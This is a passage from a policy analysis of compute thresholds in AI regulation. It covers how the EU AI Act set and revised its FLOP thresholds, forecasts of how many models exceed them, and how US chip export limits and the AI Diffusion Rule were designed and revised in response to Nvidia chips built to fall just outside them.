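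If the officials' first statement is right, European and American officials used the same estimate, but the White House wanted a threshold above GPT-4 and the European negotiators wanted one below it. The estimate mattered more in Brussels, because it is close enough to 10²⁵ that halving two of its inputs would have put GPT-4 below the threshold. Any value within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 would still have left the model covered, because the threshold is at the bottom of that range.

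On this evidence, the use of data was *supporting*. The EU had decided for political reasons to regulate the largest general-purpose models, and negotiators used estimates of existing models' compute to choose the power of ten for the threshold. Confidence in this grade is low because it rests on one press report of an official briefing, in which officials denied that lawmakers had made the comparison the grade depends on.

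In a late-2024 version of its FAQ, the European Commission wrote that training a model at the threshold was "currently estimated to cost tens of millions of Euros", citing a 2024 Epoch AI article on training costs. The article came out after the deal, so it cannot have influenced the threshold. The estimate still helped readers see that a university department or small start-up was unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

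### A second threshold, and why it rose tenfold

The Act also sets lighter duties for all providers of general-purpose models, who must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. It gives companies little help in working out whether a model is general-purpose. One recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count, but it doesn't specify how much data that is.

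In April 2025, the AI Office proposed using training compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so one figure could reflect both. Officials called compute an imperfect proxy for generality, but thought that tests of models' abilities were still too immature to use and that companies needed a measure that was easy to check. They proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for models that generate text or images, based on four widely used models that they did not name.

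| Model | Parameters | Basis of the calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion tokens, checked against chip-hours | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| B (language) | 1 billion | 4,830 chip-hours on A100 chips | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| C (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| D (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours on A100 chips | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

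The calculations use the two methods that analysts use for larger models. For Model A, the shortcut of multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives 1.98 × 10²² FLOP, and the hardware formula, with 56 per cent utilisation, gives 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. These results are close, so the individual figures are fairly reliable. However, the estimates for the four models differ by a factor of 40, so a typical value depends heavily on which models are included.

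Three months later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP. According to a footnote, the threshold changed because the earlier list included several models below 10²³ FLOP that academic groups or research non-profits had trained purely for research. Officials now considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

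PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reported that the final list had eight models, with compute from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The lowest figure matches Model C's, so the models that dropped out were apparently A and B. Removing them from the original four is enough to produce the new threshold, because it raises the geometric mean, the natural average for numbers that differ by factors, from 2.7 × 10²² to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP.

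The change also raised the amount of training data implied by the undefined phrase "a large amount of data". By the shortcut formula, a model with exactly one billion parameters reaches 10²² FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and 10²³ after about 17 trillion. A model like Model A trained today is below the threshold, but it would have been above it under the April proposal. The law firm Freshfields pointed out that fewer models would now be presumed to qualify than companies had expected.

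That made the change welcome to industry, which may have lobbied for it. The Commission took comments from model providers, other companies, researchers and civil society groups from 22 April to 22 May 2025. It presented a version to member states on 30 June and also consulted outside experts. Any of these could have told officials that their list included models nobody sold. The footnote does not credit anyone, and no known document links the change to a particular company or government.

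This is still the clearest case so far of data changing a number. The AI Office published its reasoning in April, before it saw any responses, and tied the threshold to the compute typical of models with about a billion parameters. When the list of models changed, the threshold changed with it. The use of data was *decisive*. That rating would have to be lowered if it turned out that officials had first agreed to raise the threshold and then looked for a list to justify it, which is possible because the Commission selected the models itself. Officials removed the research models because of a judgement about whom the law was for, not because of any error in their figures, which were as good as the others.

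The exact figure matters less than a tenfold change suggests, because the threshold is only "indicative". A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is versatile enough. The July guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules, so most companies will presumably follow its interpretation.

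### Advice to raise the upper threshold

The July guidelines did not change the 10²⁵ threshold, because doing so requires a delegated act. This is a form of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself and that the Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt one "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments.

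The Commission had asked for advice on this. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, had worked on the technical side of the Act since 2020. After the December 2023 deal, it studied the rules on general-purpose models internally and concluded that more scientific work was needed. From September 2024 to June 2025 it worked closely with the AI Office to manage a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six reports. The one on compute is by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Their co-authors are Lennart Heim, who had defended compute thresholds with Koessler the year before, and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI.

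Erben and colleagues based their review on published research, Epoch AI's data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and ran no new experiments. They warned that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, because the methods for training leading models had changed so much. They were most confident about measurement. The hardware method and the parameter method usually give results within a factor of two of each other, even when analysts have to guess some inputs. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. They therefore recommended that providers report estimates from both methods, and that officials treat a tenfold gap between them as a sign that something is wrong.

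They advised raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argued that 10²⁵ already captured too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that officials have limited staff to examine them. In their view, a compute threshold works best when it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggested that the Commission review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models are above it, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become.

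Better training methods, which let smaller models do more, are a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues thought that compute was still growing faster than efficiency, but added that measuring efficiency at the largest scales is too expensive. The case for raising the threshold therefore depends on comparing growth in compute with efficiency gains that are poorly known.

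They discussed three ways to keep the threshold current. The Commission could tie it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at one tenth of that run's compute. It could review the threshold at fixed dates, or it could have a permanent expert body assess it continuously. They leaned towards the expert body, because it would build up expertise and could react to sudden advances. They saw a risk in all three that companies would time or shape their disclosures to influence the result.

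Sevilla's role deserves some scrutiny, because the data on growth in training compute, on the link between compute and performance and on the number of models above 10²⁵ all come from his organisation, Epoch AI. Epoch AI does not sell chips or models and has no obvious commercial interest in whether the threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. But the Commission relied on one group for both the measurements and part of the advice on what to do about them. If Epoch AI's methods overstate the number of large models, the study would probably not reveal it. The Centre stated that the views were the authors' own.

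When the Joint Research Centre published the six reports in October 2025, it stated that the experts' work had informed the July guidelines, and the Commission acknowledged their input in the guidelines. The influence is easiest to see on measurement, where the AI Office's consultation paper and the experts' study give the same two formulas, though both were already standard. The advice to raise the 10²⁵ threshold has had no visible effect.

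### How many models there are, and how many there will be

Erben and colleagues supported their warning about staff with a forecast, based on Epoch AI's data, of how many models would be above 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. The forecasts for the three dates ranged from 25 models to 2,007, and they described the projections of hundreds of models by 2026 as aggressive. A range that wide could mean anything from a light workload to an impossible one. Judging by Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025, the real number has been near the bottom of the range.

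A narrower forecast had come out in April 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would pass fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. Kumar was at the University of Edinburgh and Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their approach has five steps:

1. Project the total compute that developers will use for training in each year, from past growth.
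2. Look at how developers have divided this total between small and large models in the past.
3. Apply that division to the projected totals, which gives the compute available for models of each size.
4. Divide the compute for each size by what one model of that size needs. The result is the number of models.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, to get a range.

To illustrate step 4 with invented numbers, suppose developers use 10²⁷ FLOP for training in a year and put a third of it into models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If a typical model in that band takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, there will be about eleven of them. If the total grows fourfold and the band keeps its share, there will be about 44. In reality some of the growth goes into larger models, so the method assumes that developers will keep dividing computing power between model sizes in roughly the way they have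 in the past. That assumption could fail if a few companies put most of their computing power into one enormous training run, or moved it from training to running finished models. Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, but such a test cannot detect future changes in strategy.

They forecast, with 90 per cent ranges, that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. They also expect each year to add more new models than the year before. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those two points gives between 45 and 95 by the end of 2028, depending on whether the dates refer to the start or the end of the year, so the two forecasts are compatible.

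| Source | Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | mid-2025 | 33, or up to 55 with unclear cases | not given |
| Erben and colleagues, forecast | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 | not given |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2026 | not given | 10 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2030 | not given | more than 200 |

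If the number of models grew at a constant rate from 33 in mid-2025 to either end of Kumar and Manning's forecast range for 2028, it would be roughly 55 to 85 at the end of 2026. That is several times the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought a threshold should identify, but far fewer than hundreds.

Raising the threshold once, to 10²⁶, would postpone the problem, which is presumably why the experts who advised it also wanted two reviews a year. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as Erben and colleagues assumed, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth. Even the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 puts more models above 10²⁶ than the 33 that were above 10²⁵ in 2025. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators using compute thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

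A threshold relative to the largest run would avoid this. Kumar and Manning estimated that 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, with little change from 2025 to 2028. That is close to the number Erben and colleagues wanted. But setting such a threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run. GPT-4.5's training compute is estimated at 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of it could have been anywhere between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and officials could not have told whether GPT-4 was above it. A company planning a model would have the same problem, and a competitor's announcement could also change the threshold during training.

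### Why the counts differ

When developers disclose too little about a model, Epoch AI has to infer its training compute from test scores. The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, which matters little for a model far above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but could put one estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the wrong side. With an error of a factor of three, any model estimated at between about 0.3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including GPT-4, could be misclassified. Counts therefore change when analysts revise old estimates, even in months with no new releases.

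Analysts also have to decide what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats the many versions of Llama 3.1 405B as one. The AI Office's April consultation paper generally did the same, except that if a company modified its own model using more than a third of the systemic-risk compute threshold, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, officials would presume a significant change in risk and treat the result as a distinct model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's compute for post-training. For a model whose main training run was the size of GPT-4's, the same proportion would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for the result to count as a new model under the AI Office's proposal but not in Epoch AI's database.

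Under the Commission's FAQ, a model modified by another company is now treated as new only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. That limit rises with the size of the original, so few adaptations of the largest models will reach it. If the Commission had counted every adaptation as a new model, the official number could have been many times Epoch AI's.

Whether the count is a problem also depends on what officials have to do with each model. In the consultation paper, the AI Office expected a separate risk assessment and technical safeguards for each distinct model, but it allowed a provider to set up its internal oversight once and use it for all of them. In late 2024 the Commission wrote that only a handful of companies were developing models in this class. Officials would have less work with 33 models from a dozen companies than with 33 models from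 33 different companies, but none of the published forecasts counts providers.

Since August 2025, providers have had to report their models and compute figures to the Commission, which should now have better information than any outside analyst. It may still miss companies that fail to report. Erben and colleagues suggested looking for these companies by comparing test scores with declared compute, tracking who owns large clusters, and protecting employees who come forward.

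### Why 10²⁵ has stayed

In April 2026, the European Commission still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP in its FAQ, and noted its duty to adjust the number when necessary. It had not changed the threshold despite rising counts, nearly a year after Epoch AI found 33 models above it and the Commission's own experts recommended 10²⁶. Quinn Emanuel expected the Commission to refine its thresholds over time as companies complained of the burden, and asked whether compute would remain the main measure after DeepSeek reportedly built a strong model with limited computing power.

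The case for changing the threshold is stronger than it was in 2023. The Act presumes that every model above 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That was true of GPT-4 at the time of the deal. The leading models now use far more training compute than GPT-4 did, and whether a new model trained with GPT-4's compute is less capable than them depends on how much its developers have gained from better methods. The late-2024 FAQ stated that the threshold was meant to keep singling out the most advanced models, and that the Commission could adjust it or add others. By that standard the threshold is too low, because dozens of models exceed it.

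But the Commission also has reasons to wait before raising the threshold. A higher threshold would release existing models from their duties just as the Commission's power to fine began. Better training methods mean that a model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP may be more capable than GPT-4 was, and if that level of ability was worrying in 2023, it may still be worrying. A provider that thinks its model is harmless can say so in its notification. If the threshold is too low, officials can reject weak cases later, but if it is too high, they have to find the dangerous smaller models themselves and designate them one at a time.

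The Commission is not known to have officially explained its choice, and it is unclear whether it ever formally decided to keep the number. The data were available in time and pointed towards a change, but keeping the number does not prove that they had no effect. The Act requires a change only "when necessary", and the Commission has not stated how many models would make one necessary. Officials may have judged that they had enough staff for the number of models counted, in which case the data supported the decision to wait. They may equally have left the matter until after the start of enforcement without looking at the data. The grade for keeping 10²⁵ is "cannot be determined".

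## The 2023 rewrite of United States chip export limits

The United States Commerce Department introduced limits on exporting AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia soon began selling China chips that fell just outside the limits, and in October 2023 the department rewrote them to cover those chips. The European Commission, by contrast, has kept its training compute threshold while dozens of models have passed it. Anyone can check a chip's published specifications against the export limits, so it is easier to work out what a different limit would have changed for chips than for training compute.

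### The two-part test of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and told exporters to expect a refusal in most cases. The bureau said in the published rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

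A chip needed a licence only if it met both parts of a test:

- **Transfer speed.** The chip could exchange data with other chips, apart from working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all its connections.
- **Computing performance.** The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. In the Bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give 4,800.

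The test presumably included transfer speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections between the chips leave them idle more of the time.

These limits closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100. The chip does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the performance limit. Its transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second is exactly the other limit. The government had already told Nvidia in August 2022 to stop selling its best data-centre chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI*. Officials probably started from the A100's specifications and set both limits just low enough to include it.

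### Nvidia's chips for China

Since a chip needed a licence only if it met both parts of the test, Nvidia could keep the A100's computing speed and lower only its transfer speed. It released this version, the A800, in November 2022. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* gives the A800's transfer speed as 300 gigabytes per second, half the A100's, while other published specifications give 400. Both are below 600, so the A800 needed no licence, although its computing performance was 4,992, the same as the A100's. Nvidia made a similar version of its next and much faster chip, the H100. This version, the H800, kept the H100's speed on the 16-bit numbers used in training.

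How much slower transfers delayed a Chinese developer depended on the share of training time the chips spent exchanging data. In a hypothetical training run where that share was a fifth, halving the transfer speed would make the run take 20 per cent longer. If the share was three fifths, the run would take 60 per cent longer. Developers can also rearrange the calculation so that chips exchange less data. The transfer-speed test could therefore work only if training depended heavily on the connections between chips and developers could do little to reduce that dependence.

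### Total Processing Performance and performance density

The Bureau announced the new limits on 17 October 2023. They no longer include transfer speed, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a law firm's summary, confirms. The limits now use two other measures, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

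- Total Processing Performance (TPP) = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

TPP includes the factor of two because chipmakers' data sheets count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. For most chips, TPP is therefore the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. It is nearly the same as the 2022 performance measure but has a stricter definition. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the area includes only dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

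| TPP | Performance density | Sending a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence needed, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | exporter must notify the Bureau first |
| 1,600 up to 4,800 | 3.2 up to 5.92 | exporter must notify the Bureau first |
| below all of these | | no licence needed under these limits |

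The Bureau and other agencies have 25 days to review a sale in either of the two notification rows and can block it. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those for gaming computers, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800 and need only a notification otherwise.

The limit on performance density makes it harder for buyers to get around the performance limit by ordering more, smaller chips. If an H100 were cut into five equal chips, each would have a fifth of its TPP, or about 3,200, well below the 4,800 limit. But each would also have a fifth of the die area, so its density would be the same as the H100's, far above 5.92, and it would need a licence. Cutting the H100 into ten would bring each chip just below a TPP of 1,600, the level below which the limits don't apply. The Bureau evidently thought that connecting so many small chips would be too much trouble.

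### The A800, the H100 and the H20

The A800 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the limit of 4,800, so it needs a licence whatever its density. The performance limit had not changed, and the A800 came under the new rule only because its transfer speed no longer mattered.

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 3.17 times as many as an A100 by Epoch AI's conversion into H100-equivalents. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Dividing that by the chip's die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4.

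Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the rewrite. Its commonly reported speed is 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its die is also 814 square millimetres:

- 148 × 16 = 2,368
- 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density requires notification. The limits also cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density is at least 3.2, but the H20's is 2.9. The H20 would have required notification if it had been 2 per cent faster, or equally fast on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres.

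| Chip | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | not needed | outside | licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | licence | licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | outside | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | outside | outside |

The H20 is close to the fastest chip Nvidia could have sold freely. A chip with a TPP just above 2,400 would need a density below 1.6 to avoid notification. That would require more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, almost twice the area of the H100's die. Nvidia would have had to join several dies and leave most of their area nearly idle.

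In effect, officials were willing to let China buy chips such as the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed as measured by TPP. TPP does not include memory speed, though, and because the transfer-speed test had been dropped, Nvidia could make a chip's connections as fast as it liked without bringing the chip under the limits. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported that the H20 stayed outside the limits until the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it in April 2025.

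### The Bureau's reasons and evidence

The Bureau wrote that it had continued to study the 2022 controls after they took effect and had learned that "certain additional ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips) "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name these chips, but the A800 and H800 fit the description best. The Bureau argued that such capability would help China develop AI models for designing weapons, planning military operations and carrying out cyberattacks.

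It said its information came from open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community. It also cited the American intelligence agencies' published threat assessment of February 2023, which described China as rapidly improving its AI. But neither its explanation of the new limits nor its replies to comments gives a chip's specifications, a sales figure or the result of a test comparing training speeds, so readers have to take on trust its central finding that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones.

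Public comments influenced the formula. The 2022 rule had asked whether "a broader or different scope of control" was needed, and the Bureau received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. Commenters complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for the word "operations". Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation instead of two would halve the A100's score to 2,496. The Bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and worked out the new definition with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, one of its industry advisory groups.

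Most of these comments were requests for clarity. The Bureau's summary of comments on the chip definition includes no request to drop the transfer-speed test. One commenter asked for a better explanation of how to calculate transfer speed. The Bureau replied that it was keeping this measure in the revised rule, but the revised limits do not contain it. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, which would mean that officials decided to drop the test fairly late.

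The Bureau was more open about why it added performance density. It wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". It cited no case of anyone doing this, so it seems to have been trying to prevent what Nvidia might do next.

The Bureau did not explain how it chose the new numbers, but some look like fractions of the old limit. A TPP of 2,400 is half of 4,800, and 1,600 is a third. The density limit of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimetres, almost exactly the size of the H100's. Officials may have taken the most powerful full-size chip that the old limit allowed and applied its density to smaller ones. If so, they used little new data to choose the numbers.

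The rewrite also required licences for exports to many more countries, because the Bureau had found credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It did not limit how many chips each country could buy, but the government later took up that idea.

### How many chips reached China

No official count of A800 and H800 deliveries is public. The best-known figures come from an August 2023 Financial Times report, summarised by Data Center Dynamics, that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Of this, $1 billion was for delivery in 2023, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion was for 2024. Li (2023), covering the same story for the Chinese business site TMTPost, added that ByteDance alone had ordered 70,000 A800s for 2024 for $700 million. Both orders work out at about $10,000 per chip,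 so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

If all 100,000 A800s arrived, their combined computing speed was about that of 31,500 H100s, or four times that of the cluster OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. Slower connections between the chips would have made them somewhat less useful than this comparison suggests. The figure excludes H800s and purchases by all other Chinese buyers.

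Other reports make the total less certain. Tom's Hardware repeated a Chinese report that ByteDance alone had ordered about 100,000 chips in 2023, some A100s and some H800s. That figure cannot easily be added to the Financial Times figure because the two may include some of the same orders. Fortune (2023) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023. But Li (2023) reported in TMTPost in late October that Tencent and ByteDance had received none of the many H800s they had bought. Both could be true if the undelivered H800s were part of the 2024 orders. Chinese companies probably received around 100,000 A800s before the rewrite, and an unknown number of H800s.

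The orders for 2024 were much larger. By the time the rewrite came out, the Journal put them at more than $5 billion, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of them before the new limits were due to take effect on 17 November. TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023) reported that on 23 October the government told Nvidia the limits applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, another data-centre chip. No official reason for the earlier date is known, but officials may have wanted to stop the rushed deliveries. In its replies to comments, the Bureau had defended the quick start of the 2022 controls on similar grounds, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

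There is little sign that sales figures prompted the rewrite. Data Center Dynamics reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling A800s because they feared new restrictions, so buyers expected a tighter rule before the size of their orders became public. Officials could have seen private figures earlier, but exporters did not need licences for the A800 and H800, so the Bureau did not receive applications listing the quantities. The 2023 rule also changed the export paperwork to give the government "greater transparency into what items are being exported", which suggests that the Bureau's existing records did not show this well.

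The Bureau's case for closing the gap was based on what the chips could do, so it would have been much the same if China had bought 20,000 A800s instead of 100,000. But large orders may have made the problem more urgent, and Nvidia may have shared its sales figures privately, so the grade for the sales figures is "cannot be determined".

### Did the performance data change the rule?

The argument that they did starts from the design of the 2022 test, which combined a performance limit with a limit on transfer speed. The performance limit alone would have covered every chip as fast as the A100, so officials must have believed that a chip with slower connections would be much less useful for training. A year later they had learned that this was wrong, and they removed the transfer speed limit but kept the performance limit of 4,800.

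The sceptical view is that officials had already decided to keep such chips from China and only needed a better formula. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States could no longer be content with staying a couple of generations ahead. When a commenter quoted him, the Bureau replied that the 2022 controls were consistent with that policy. The 2022 rule was interim, and the Bureau expected to amend it. The A800's specifications had shown since November 2022 that Nvidia had found a way around the rule. On this view, the Bureau would have closed the gap whatever it learned about training, and it added the finding later as a justification.

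The sceptics are right that the government had settled its aim in 2022 without any figures on the A800, but that aim did not determine whether the A800 had to be restricted. Officials said that they wanted focused controls that did not interfere unduly with ordinary trade, and the new limits still allowed weaker chips, including the H20, which was close to the limit. If the A800 had taken, for example, three times as long as the A100 to train a model, the 2022 test would have been working as intended, and officials would have had a good reason not to restrict the chip. Informed people could have believed that figure in October 2022, because the test was based on the assumption that slow connections between chips mattered.

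The grade for the performance data is therefore *decisive*, with moderate confidence. The Bureau did not publish the evidence behind its finding, so nobody outside the government can check how large the difference in training speed was or when officials learned of it. The grade would fall to *supporting* if a document showed that officials had planned to drop the transfer-speed test as soon as Nvidia announced the A800, before anyone had assessed how well the chip trained models.

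The limits and the chip specifications are both precise, so the effect of the data is easy to see in this case. That precision also allowed Nvidia to design around the limits twice. The Bureau takes a chip's speed from the highest figure in the maker's own published material, so Nvidia knows before it builds a chip exactly where it will fall relative to the limits.

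## The AI Diffusion Rule: chip quotas by country and a moving threshold for models

The controls of 2022 and 2023 limited which chips American companies could sell abroad. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited how many they could sell and, for the first time, controlled the export of trained AI models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, which probably never stopped a sale. The rule is still worth studying because officials wrote estimates of computing power, and a way of updating one of them, into export law.

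### Three groups of countries

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology", which called for fewer chip exports, but also that the world's AI should run "on American rails", which called for more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tried to serve both aims by sorting countries into three groups.

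The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models. The most restricted group consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, for which the Bureau left the existing restrictions in place.

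Well over a hundred countries fell in between. This middle group included India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia and some members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal. Sellers needed a licence for large orders to these countries, and the Bureau would approve licences only up to a quota for each country.

The Bureau chose the allies because their governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted and their business environment would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served shared interests. It published no scores or trade figures to show how it had applied these criteria, so it is unclear how close Poland came to being included alongside Germany.

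### From total computing power to chips

The Bureau set the total quota for 2025 through 2027 at 790,000,000 in Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed it had adopted in 2023. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this was about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its quota doubled.

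The quota counted computing power, so a faster chip used up more of it. A country that bought only chips that were two and a half times as fast as the H100 would have reached the limit after buying 20,000.

Each customer could buy up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the quota. Running at a third of peak speed, that many H100s would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the Bureau had good reason to treat such orders as harmless.

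The quota also excluded chips belonging to trusted data-centre operators, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Operators could apply for one of two kinds of trusted status. Both required strict physical and digital security, no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of China or other embargoed countries, and a report on chip inventories every six months.

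"Universal" status was for companies based in the United States or an allied country, and let them build data centres anywhere except in the embargoed countries. The limits were shares of the company's total AI computing power:

- no more than 25 per cent outside the United States and its 18 allies
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States

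An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 of them in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 of those in Malaysia. It would have had to spread the chips across at least four countries to reach 250,000. The 70,000 limit was still higher than Malaysia's entire quota.

Companies from the middle group were also eligible for "National" status, which applied to one country at a time. The Bureau gave each operator with this status a ceiling in TPP that rose every quarter until early 2027.

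| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, doubled after assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national operator, early 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| One national operator, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
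| One national operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The cap of 50,000 chips per country applied only to buyers that had not obtained trusted status, so a country's total could exceed it. Several national operators could work in the same country, each with its own ceiling, and in 2027 a single one could have held more than six times that country's quota.

### The data behind the limits

The operators' ceilings are exact multiples of 15,825. The first, 633,000,000, is 40,000 times that number, and the last is 320,000 times. Officials evidently chose round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. They seem to have done the same for the country quota, since 50,000 × 15,825 is 791 million, which rounds to 790 million. The Bureau explained how it arrived at the numbers of chips for the ceilings, but not for the country quota.

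The Bureau of Industry and Security said it based the ceilings on "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and of how fast those clusters would grow over three years. It set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the size it expected leading developers to need. It published neither the analysis nor its sources, but its forecast can be inferred from the ceilings. The ceiling for early 2026 was 120,000 H100s, so the Bureau presumably thought that leading developers needed about that many in early 2025. By the same reasoning, it expected them to need about 320,000 in early 2026.

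The first of these figures fits what outsiders knew. Epoch AI put the cluster that trained GPT-4.5, released the month after the rule, at between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, and SemiAnalysis had been writing about clusters of 100,000 since 2024. The growth rate looks cautious, since the ceilings triple in the first year and grow by a factor of 2.7 in the second, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. The two rates are compatible if some of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs. But if the Bureau had raised its ceilings by a factor of 4.1 a year, an operator starting at 40,000 H100s would have had a ceiling of about 670,000 in early 2027, twice the published one.

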